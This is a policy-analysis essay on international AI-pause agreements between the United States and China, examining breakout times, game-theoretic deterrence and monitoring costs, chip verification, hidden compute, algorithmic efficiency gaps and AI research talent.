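The timing of the cuts changes the comparison more. Gan's cuts take effect when the leader halts. If the leader halved diffusion earlier, while still running at full speed, the follower would fall further behind before the halt. In the simple formula, the lead would gradually grow from six months toward 12 and the catch-up time toward 24, with half of the extra lead in place after about ten months. Halving the follower's own research in advance would bring the lead to only about 7 months and the catch-up time to about 17. Early security measures would therefore gain much more time than the table suggests.

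Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued for both kinds of measure. It wrote that acting now against distillation and the evasion of export controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has an interest in this policy because it competes with the Chinese developers it wants to slow, but the formula also gives a 12-month lead if diffusion is halved. A 24-month lead would require cutting diffusion by three-quarters, or by less if limits on chips were also tightened.

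## Is an agreement stable when one party can break out much faster?

An agreement can be stable even when one party can break out much faster than the other. It takes little monitoring to deter a slow party that would need a year to break out. But the monitoring must also deter the fast party, and if it doesn't, the slow party may have only weeks to respond.

### The security dilemma

Two rival states may both prefer an agreement to a race and still end up racing, because each would gain most by advancing while the other kept its word, and lose most if the roles were reversed. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) also points out that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even when the states want nothing from each other. A government might buy AI chips only to keep up in case its rival cheats, but the chips also shorten its own breakout time,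 and the rival has to plan for that whatever the motive.

Jervis used two games to explain when states cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, the outcome they all like best, but a hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit will chase one too. The only reason to leave the hunt is fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so temptation as well as fear can lead players to cheat. If they play only once, cheating is the only rational choice.

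Jervis thought the fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was secure enough on its island to let an aggressor show its intentions before reacting. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. In an AI agreement, a state with a long response window would be in something like Britain's position, and a state with a short one in something like Austria's. Jervis also saw a drawback when a state's safety comes from superior strength, because the state can use that strength to exploit others.

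### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan's game quantifies this problem. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance. Each then chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

| What the two states do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff before monitoring costs |
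|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One advances and gets no answer in time | 20% | 3.2 for that state, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

In Gan's example, each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of the control if both pause or both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 to each state, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the state that breaks out. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states race if there is no monitoring.

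Inspectors find violations at random times, at some average rate per month. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a state, and breaking out undetected is worth 3.2. If inspectors find the violation while the other state can still respond, that state restarts its own programme, and the cheating state ends up with 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is detected in time. On average, it is worth the same as keeping the agreement when the chance of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

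Inspectors can deter a breakout that they would probably miss, because the loss is about twice the gain. In Gan's main example, which assumes that restarting takes no time, the leader has 12 months to respond to the follower. An average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, gives a 32% chance of detection over those 12 months.

If the follower tried to break out anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government might try because it valued control more than Gan assumed, liked to gamble or underestimated the inspectors. More monitoring would lower its chances, but neither state will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from an agreement instead of a race. Gan assumed that monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so the highest rate they would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Even at that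 rate, a 12-month breakout would succeed 51% of the time.

The shorter the response window, the more often inspectors must find violations. At *m* findings a month, a breakout escapes detection for *w* months with probability e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Bringing this down to 68% requires

*m* = 0.383/*w*.

At a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, *m* reaches 0.056, the most the states are willing to pay for. If the window is shorter, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth, and at least one state will refuse to sign.

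Any time the leader needs to restart comes out of its 12 months, so it can take at most about five months to respond. Responding in that time would be easy if the leader only had to return idle chips to research, but harder if the agreement had required it to dismantle its data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12.

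### Would a state really restart?

A threat to restart deters only if the state would be better off carrying it out. In Gan's example it would be, because the state values a race at 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. Restarting wins back a share of control, but it costs more and makes a catastrophe more likely. If the other numbers stay the same, the threat stops being credible once the chance that a race causes a catastrophe exceeds 53%.

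Gan's calibration uses a scenario well above that level, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join it in a race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Gan found that the leader's threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of pausing, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

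Jervis identified the same problem in the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. A player who expects the other to defect has to give way. Fear of a race therefore makes governments more willing to sign an agreement but less able to enforce it by threatening to race. They would need another way to enforce it, such as sanctions or sabotage.

A follower may also have too little to gain from restarting. Gan assumes that a timely restart gives each state half of the control again. With his other numbers unchanged, a follower that expected to recover less than a third of the control would do better to wait. A state with a seventh of the leader's chips could easily expect that little, especially if the leader had a head start of several months.

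### Why near equals need more monitoring

Gan found that an agreement between equals needs more monitoring than one between unequal parties. In the table, the follower always starts six months behind. Its initial speed is the same in the first four rows, but the share that comes from diffusion rather than its own research falls with each row, reaching zero in the fourth. In the last row, the follower still gets nothing from diffusion but has as much compute as the leader, so its initial speed is higher.

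| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter it | Can the agreement start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 0.042 | Yes |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 0.050 | Yes |
| 71% | 6.0 months | 0.064 | No |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 0.087 | No |

A follower's own research, unlike diffusion, doesn't contribute less as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. This result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If Gan's monitoring cost were halved, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and every agreement in the table could start.

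China's share of compute suggested that its research would run at about 38% of the American speed and that it would need about eight months to catch up. If the United States needed one month to restart, it would have seven months to respond, barely more than the critical value of 6.89 months.

A larger lead can make up for a smaller advantage in compute. Gan calculated that, if the follower gets nothing from diffusion, the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months ahead when the two have equal compute, 7.3 months when the follower has half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months when it has a quarter.

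If the two states are also equal in capability, a state that breaks out is ahead from the first day. If even a slight lead is decisive, meaning that the other state can no longer recover its position, no monitoring can deter a breakout. Whether equals can have an agreement therefore depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. With Gan's costs, the agreement can start if a breakout needs at least 6.89 months of full-speed progress to become decisive, but not if it needs less.

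Nobody knows how large a decisive lead would be, and it may depend on whether the rival has nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a lead of a few months would not give either the United States or China a decisive advantage over the other. But governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, so a government that thought a six-month lead was decisive would behave as if it were.

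### The case for parity

Gan's comparison is about how much time a state has to respond. Two other models cover which states want to pause at all, and their results are less favourable to unequal pairs.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change the speed of their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of that knowledge. In the equilibrium with restraint, a leader eventually pauses, but a follower always races until it catches up, because racing makes it more profitable and adds no danger while it is behind. The two pause together only when they are level, and even then only if they have not gone too far beyond what is safe. Fudenberg and Koh thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. They also found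 that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for longer, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once between racing and pausing. Its formulas make a mutual pause easiest when the states are evenly matched, although its text says the temptation to race is strongest then. With the paper's values for a winner-takes-all race, in which racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, two equal states can both pause if they consider a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one state has a 75% chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause when that ratio is at least 0.3, but the state that is behind will join only at 2.9 or more, because it loses less by gambling.

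A laboratory experiment also suggests that trailing players pose the greater danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race mattered more than their attitudes to risk or the level of risk the experimenters set, neither of which predicted how often they chose unsafe development. Once one player acted unsafely, the other was more likely to do so too. Players in a simplified game are poor stand-ins for governments, but the pattern fits both models.

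Gan's game gives a similar result when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 55% of the control in a race and keep the same share under the agreement. The follower's payoff from mutual restraint falls from 2.5 to 2.32, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the follower is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. The critical window rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months, and to 11.15 months if the leader's share is 60%. At about 62% it passes 12 months, and even the slow follower in Gan's main example can no longer be part of an agreement. A government with seven times its rival's compute might well expect more than 62%.

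A wide gap gives the leader more time to catch the follower cheating, but it also gives the follower more reason to cheat. Gan varied the two effects separately, so we can't tell from the model which would be stronger.

### How long does the slower state have?

Gan calculated how long the leader would have to respond to the follower, but assumed that the follower would also have 12 months to respond to the leader. This assumption removes much of the danger that unequal breakout times create. In the two-state example at the start, the slower state B had only one month to respond to A. To deter A within that month, inspectors would need to find violations at a rate of 0.38 a month, nearly seven times the highest rate that either state in Gan's game would pay for.

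A's long window against B does not help, because the agreement must deter both states. If the United States could break out in less than 6.89 months, no agreement could start at Gan's costs, however slow China was. Inspectors might be able to make 0.38 findings a month, or one every 2.6 months on average. But monitoring would have to cost about a seventh of what Gan assumed, or the two states would have to value the agreement much more.

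How long the leader needs to break out depends on where the pause begins. If both states pause at the bottom of Gan's capability scale and only the top is decisive, the follower has plenty of time to respond, because the leader needs 18 months to reach the top. But the second half of the scale takes only about three of those months, so a pause that began at the halfway point would leave the follower three months at most.

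It is also unclear why the follower in Gan's example would want to break out. It would pass the halted leader after 12 months, but then it would have nobody ahead to learn from and would have to rely on its own slow research. Even if the leader noticed nothing and restarted only when the 36-month pause ended, it would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be worth having only if it could use it, for example to coerce its rival, before the leader passed it again. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by breaking out, and the leader is the party that needs monitoring.

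The payoffs are invented too, as Gan acknowledges, and the critical window depends on them. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the window would be 8.9 months and the required chance of detection would be 50%. Even where monitoring is cheap enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each state will race if it expects the other to. The model can therefore show that an agreement is possible, but not that the states would keep it.

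### Limiting what a cheat can gain

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers stability in terms of the lead a cheater could build. It proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to other states how the owner had used the chips. If a state can check its rival's chips almost continuously, it can abandon the agreement soon after the rival does, so the rival gets only a small head start.

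In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × the first cheat's chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assumed that the value of winning was 1.5 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90%. A state would then cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was at least 74%. They thought a state was very unlikely to be that confident if cheating would be detected quickly, because its chance of winning would stay close to 50%.

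This threshold is probably too high, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, a 61% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating the better choice.

The secure processors could also block forbidden uses directly, but Aarne and Petrie thought this might make an agreement less stable. A state that secretly found a way around the block could use its chips freely while its rival was still looking for a way to unlock its own. If the agreement relied only on verification, the rival could restart the forbidden uses at once.

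Fast detection also does less to stabilize an agreement between unequal states, because it limits the extra lead a state gains by cheating but not the lead it already had. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would not join an agreement, although they suggested it might. Racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. The leader would prefer to sign only if the chance of catastrophe were at least about 17%, rather than the 10% they assumed.

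The leader is the reluctant party in this model, while in Gan's game with unequal stakes it was the follower, because the two differ in what each state gets under the agreement. Aarne and Petrie assumed equal benefits, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. In Gan's game, each state keeps the share of control it would have won in a race, so the follower has less to lose if it cheats.

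## What if a state cannot tell how fast its rival could break out?

The examples so far treated each breakout time as a known number. A real government would have only a range of estimates for its rival, and it would have to prepare for the short end of that range. The two states might then fail to agree even if neither could break out quickly.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a state needs 6 months in all to detect and respond to a breakout. It thinks its rival's breakout time is probably 12 months but could be as short as 3 or as long as 36.

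| Rival's breakout time | Chance | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | −3 months |
| 12 months | 60% | +6 months |
| 36 months | 30% | +30 months |

The average breakout time is 18.3 months, about three times as long as the state needs to respond. Yet in one case in ten, its response would come three months late. The longer margins in the other cases don't make up for this, because a state with 30 months to spare is hardly safer than one with 6. Planners therefore look at the shortest plausible breakout time.

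How much a 10% risk matters depends on the stakes. Say that a kept agreement is worth 1 to the state, compared with having no agreement, and that a missed breakout costs it 20. Let *q* be the chance that the rival cheats if its breakout time is 3 months. If the state loses nothing when it stops a slower breakout in time, the agreement is worth

(1 − 0.1*q*) − 20 × 0.1*q* = 1 − 2.1*q*.

The state should sign only if *q* is below about 48%. More generally, it can accept up to a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of a missed breakout.

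A 48% limit is less comfortable than it might seem, even though most treaty partners don't cheat at the first opportunity, because the rival knows its own breakout time better than anyone else does. If it could finish in three months, it would know that it would probably succeed, so it is most likely to cheat in the one case where the state can't stop it.

Faster detection and response can substitute for better knowledge of the rival. If the state cut the time it needs for both from six months to two, it would be safe in all three cases. If it needed 13 months, it would be exposed in seven cases out of ten, and *q* would have to be below 7%.

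The factor of 20 also matters a lot. In Gan's game, a missed breakout leaves a state 0.4 worse off than a race, while mutual restraint leaves it 1.5 better off. With those payoffs, the state could accept up to a 79% chance of a missed breakout. Worst-case planning therefore makes sense mainly for governments that think a rival's AI could destroy or permanently dominate them.

Both governments may plan this way, which makes the security dilemma worse. Two states would both be safe if each needed 12 months to break out and six months to respond to the other's breakout. But if each feared that the other needed only three months to break out, both might buy more chips until their breakout times fell to nearly three months.

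### What outsiders cannot see

Covert compute is the easiest unknown to quantify. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the central estimate of 660,000 is untraced. This range alone would change China's breakout time in the earlier calculation from 14 months to anywhere between about 9 and 17 months.

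Unreleased models are harder to estimate. A laboratory can keep its best model secret for months, and a copy fits on ordinary storage drives. If a state's secret model were three months of full-speed work ahead of its public one, its breakout time would be three months shorter than outsiders believed.

Research may leave even less trace. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result has roughly the same effect as doubling the chips, and a few researchers might keep it secret. In the nine-month case, it would cut the breakout time to less than five months, which is shorter than the six months the state in the example needs to respond. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better methods could let a state reach a forbidden capability with a training run that stays within the agreed limit. A model can also gain abilities without a new training run if its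 owner lets it use more compute when it answers.

### How many chips could a state hide?

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China would find nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, puts the share they could find at 98.5%. Most chips are in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

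In the plan's scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of these later turn up in data centres that analysts find on satellite images. Both governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Hamamoto attributes the 98.5% figure to Alexander, while the plan's main text says that each side becomes confident the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

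Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of 280 million H100-equivalents at that point in the scenario, so the missing 1.5% would be 4.2 million, more than twice the stock that ChinaTalk found inside China.

The share of missing chips could also be much higher in one country than worldwide. Alexander's conclusion that the United States could be sure of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips therefore doesn't follow from a worldwide figure. If China had a tenth of the world's compute and all the missing chips, it would be hiding 15% of its stock. An uneven split is quite likely, because smuggled chips are the hardest to trace and many of them are in China.

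According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with the hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed gives a similar order of magnitude. A project with 1.5% of the compute would run at 12% of full speed and take about eight years to do a year's work. These long estimates hold only if the pause starts early enough. If it began when the most advanced developers were only three months from the danger threshold, a hidden project with an equally good starting model would need about two years to reach it.

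Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public, so a hidden project could use the latest methods without inventing them. To limit this, the plan would have the permitted developers improve their models mainly through larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy.

A state could hardly make up for missing AI chips with ordinary devices, because it could not use enough of them in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

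All of these percentages depend on an accurate first count. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A's supposedly trustless verification still requires each side to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. Customer records make it harder to lie about chips sold openly, but they are less useful for chips made in a government's own factories, unless the other side can check those factories' past output.

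### When governments guess too high

A state that can't see what its rival is doing may attack it to be safe. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled a state that can invest in weapons and an adversary that can go to war to stop it. If the adversary can see the investment, there is peace, because the state knows that a large build-up would bring an attack and doesn't start one. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before the adversary can stop it. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state hasn't armed.

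The "missile gap" is the classic example of overestimating a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They based this largely on what Soviet factories could build, because they couldn't see actual production. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

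Estimates of AI breakout times have the same weakness, because they also start from what a state could do with its factories and chips. The Americans were lucky that missile sites are visible from above and that satellites could photograph them without Soviet permission. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it could make a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own. A government that planned for the shortest plausible time would assume that Iraq could have a bomb within months. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, though fear of an Iraqi bomb was not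 their only reason. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The group believed that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

The missile gap and Iraq show how much harm an overestimate can do, but not how often governments overestimate. Governments also underestimate, and a state that looked only at these two cases would become too relaxed.

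### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The inspections it did allow were never enough to reassure other governments.

Coe and Vaynman explain such refusals with a model of a state that could arm and a rival that could monitor it. The rival offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. The reward has to satisfy

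chance of losing the reward × reward ≥ expected benefit of trying to arm.

In a simplified example, a state's attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 10 and the attempt costs 0.2, so the expected benefit is 0.8. The state loses its reward for not arming if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. If spies and satellites would detect 5% of failed attempts, the total chance of losing the reward is 14.5%, and the reward must be worth at least 5.5 to deter the attempt. If inspectors would detect half of failed attempts, the chance is 55% and a reward of 1.5 is enough.

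Inspections make cheating much easier to deter, but they may also show the rival where to strike. If the rival learns enough to gain more from an attack than from the agreement, the state that admitted inspectors is worse off than before. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count without inspections, because inspections would have revealed too much.

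Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Drawing on their work, Daley places AI between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same vat could produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI cluster is easy to find, but the same chips may serve chatbot customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks whether a training run is legal could also learn which sites do secret work and how a leading company trains its models.

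Inspections and declarations could hurt both the leader and the follower. The leader's companies have the more valuable methods, and a careless inspection could reveal them to the follower and shorten its breakout time. A follower that declared smuggled chips would admit to evading export controls and might help the other side close the smuggling route. It might also want to hide how weak it is. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly for that reason.

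A state with a short breakout time has a further motive for secrecy. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the chance of cheating in the three-month case is 30%. The watching state will sign while it is unsure of its rival's breakout time, because 30% is below the 48% limit. If inspectors confirm that the rival could break out in three months, the limit falls to 4.8% and the watching state will refuse to sign, so the rival would be better off without the inspection. A rival with a 36-month breakout time would normally want to prove it, so refusing inspection would look suspicious. But honest states also have reasons to refuse inspection, so a refusal doesn't prove that a state has a short breakout time.

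### What inspections could settle

Some inspections could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could instead report their own location remotely, which would require less access but more new technology. Either method would reduce uncertainty about declared chips, but finding undeclared ones would also take sales records, satellite images and intelligence work.

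A search that finds nothing can't prove that a rival is hiding nothing, but it can provide enough reassurance to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the unequal burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties of AI verification, since even thousands of clean sites can't fully prove that there isn't a hidden one. Suppose the three-month case is possible only if the rival has a large hidden stock of chips, which inspectors would find 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of that case drops from 10% to about 2%. This is below 4.8%, so the watching state should sign even if it were sure that such a rival would cheat. If the rival kept inspectors away from the most likely hiding places, and they had only a 20% chance of finding the chips, finding nothing would leave the chance of that case above 8%.

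Chip inspections would reveal little about unreleased models or secret methods. To learn about those, inspectors would need access to the models, training records or researchers, which companies and governments guard most closely. Cryptographic proofs might help by letting a data centre show that its work stayed within the limits without revealing the rest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses methods based on such proofs, on human oversight and on the computing infrastructure itself, and describes them as varying in maturity. Daley doubts that the proofs alone would be enough, because a rival could combine even sparse reports with data on power use, hiring and publications, and could reanalyse its stored records later with better AI.

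### Three inspections or seven?

The nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963 show how governments decide how much doubt they can accept. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, neither number was a technical finding. They also disagreed about how inspections would work, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

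A hypothetical calculation shows why science could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose sensors record 70 ambiguous events a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one event is a secret test, three inspections have a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 37% and 68%. A government that can't tolerate a single secret test would reject both three and seven inspections. One that wants only to deter a long series of tests might accept either, since in Gan's example a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating.

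Opponents of the nuclear test ban could always point to a more ingenious way to cheat, such as muffling a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but engineers disagreed about how practical it was, and opponents chose the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, where negotiators would have to decide what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon.

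## Can equal chip limits leave breakout times unequal?

Two states with the same number of AI chips could have very different breakout times, even if inspectors had found every chip. One state might have better training methods, more experienced researchers or a stronger model to start from, and a chip limit covers none of these.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and methods in one measure, effective compute:

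effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines efficiency by how much training compute a developer saves. A new method that reaches the same capability as an old one with a quarter of the compute is four times as efficient.

Suppose an agreement gives states A and B equal stocks of chips, but A's methods are four times as efficient. A then has four times B's effective compute. If quadrupling effective compute doubles research speed, as Gan assumed for compute, a breakout that takes A 12 months would take B 24. To equalise their breakout times, the agreement would have to allow B four times as many chips as A.

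The size of the gap depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the AI Futures Project estimates ten times the compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. At that rate B would need 32 months. If the breakout took one training run and no research, the time would be inversely proportional to effective compute, so a run that took A three months would take B a year.

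### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ by a factor of 20. The oldest widely used estimate is three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about four to eight times, and Epoch AI's best guess is ten times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate of 60 times on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about three times a year, but in the efficiency of running finished models. All of these estimates rest on limited data, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used and capability tests soon become too easy.

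The rate determines how much a lag in methods lengthens a party's breakout time. If A could break out in 12 months and B uses the methods A used seven months ago, the results with equal chips are as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A's advantage in efficiency | B's breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 17 months |
| 10 times | 3.8 times | 23 months |
| 60 times | 11 times | 40 months |

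Chinese models lag American models by seven months on average. This lag reflects differences in chips as well as methods, so the lag in methods alone could be shorter, and China may even be ahead in some methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. A shortage of chips pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that save compute. Epoch AI still expects the companies with the most chips to find new methods faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute. Equal chip limits would remove that advantage for future research, but the leader would keep the methods it had already found.

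### Methods that need many chips

A new method may help a state with few chips much less than a state with many. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with the Transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, and with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times at 30 times that scale. A developer with a thirtieth of the compute would therefore have got about a quarter of the gain.

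Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes accounted for 88% of algorithmic progress up to 2023, measured in logarithms. These were the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, and the benefits of both grow with scale. In their projection for 2017 to 2025, reported in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, efficiency rises 21,400-fold as training runs grow, but only 155-fold if runs stay at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. With runs held at that size, the compute needed for a given result halves every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of this slower gain also came from the Transformer, so a period without a comparable invention would bring much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, about 9% a year, to changes that work equally well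 at any scale.

A state with few chips, or a hidden project, closes less of the gap by copying the leader's methods than one would expect from the headline rates. But under equal limits, both states could use a method at the same scale and would gain equally from it. So an agreement that raised the follower's chips to the leader's level would also make the leader's methods more valuable to the follower.

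The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. It thinks better training data explains this more easily, and good data might help a small developer as much as a large one.

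### Where researchers train and work

China now trains a large share of the world's leading AI researchers. In 2019, 29% of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had begun their careers in China. In a sample of papers from the 2025 conference, about half of the researchers had, while the share who had started in the United States had fallen from 20% to 12%. More of the Chinese graduates also stay in China for further study.

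The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers of any country, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China.

It is less clear how many Chinese researchers return from abroad. Epoch AI says the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay, and suggests pay as one reason, since early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. But DeepSeek's staff are mostly people who chose to live in China,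 so this is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general. The study also found that over half of the 356 had never had an affiliation outside China. Since DeepSeek built models close to the frontier with a largely home-grown staff of a few hundred, a shortage of researchers would probably not stop China from breaking out.

Experience at the frontier is scarcer than general talent, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the example of Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher who became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Such a move could shorten breakout time, but chip inspections would not detect it.

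### AI systems as researchers

AI systems are starting to do some of this work, so the number of human researchers matters less and the quality of a state's models matters more. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% had taken staff no time, they could have done about a third more work in total. The real gain was probably smaller, because staff still spent time supervising Claude and experiments still had to wait for chips.

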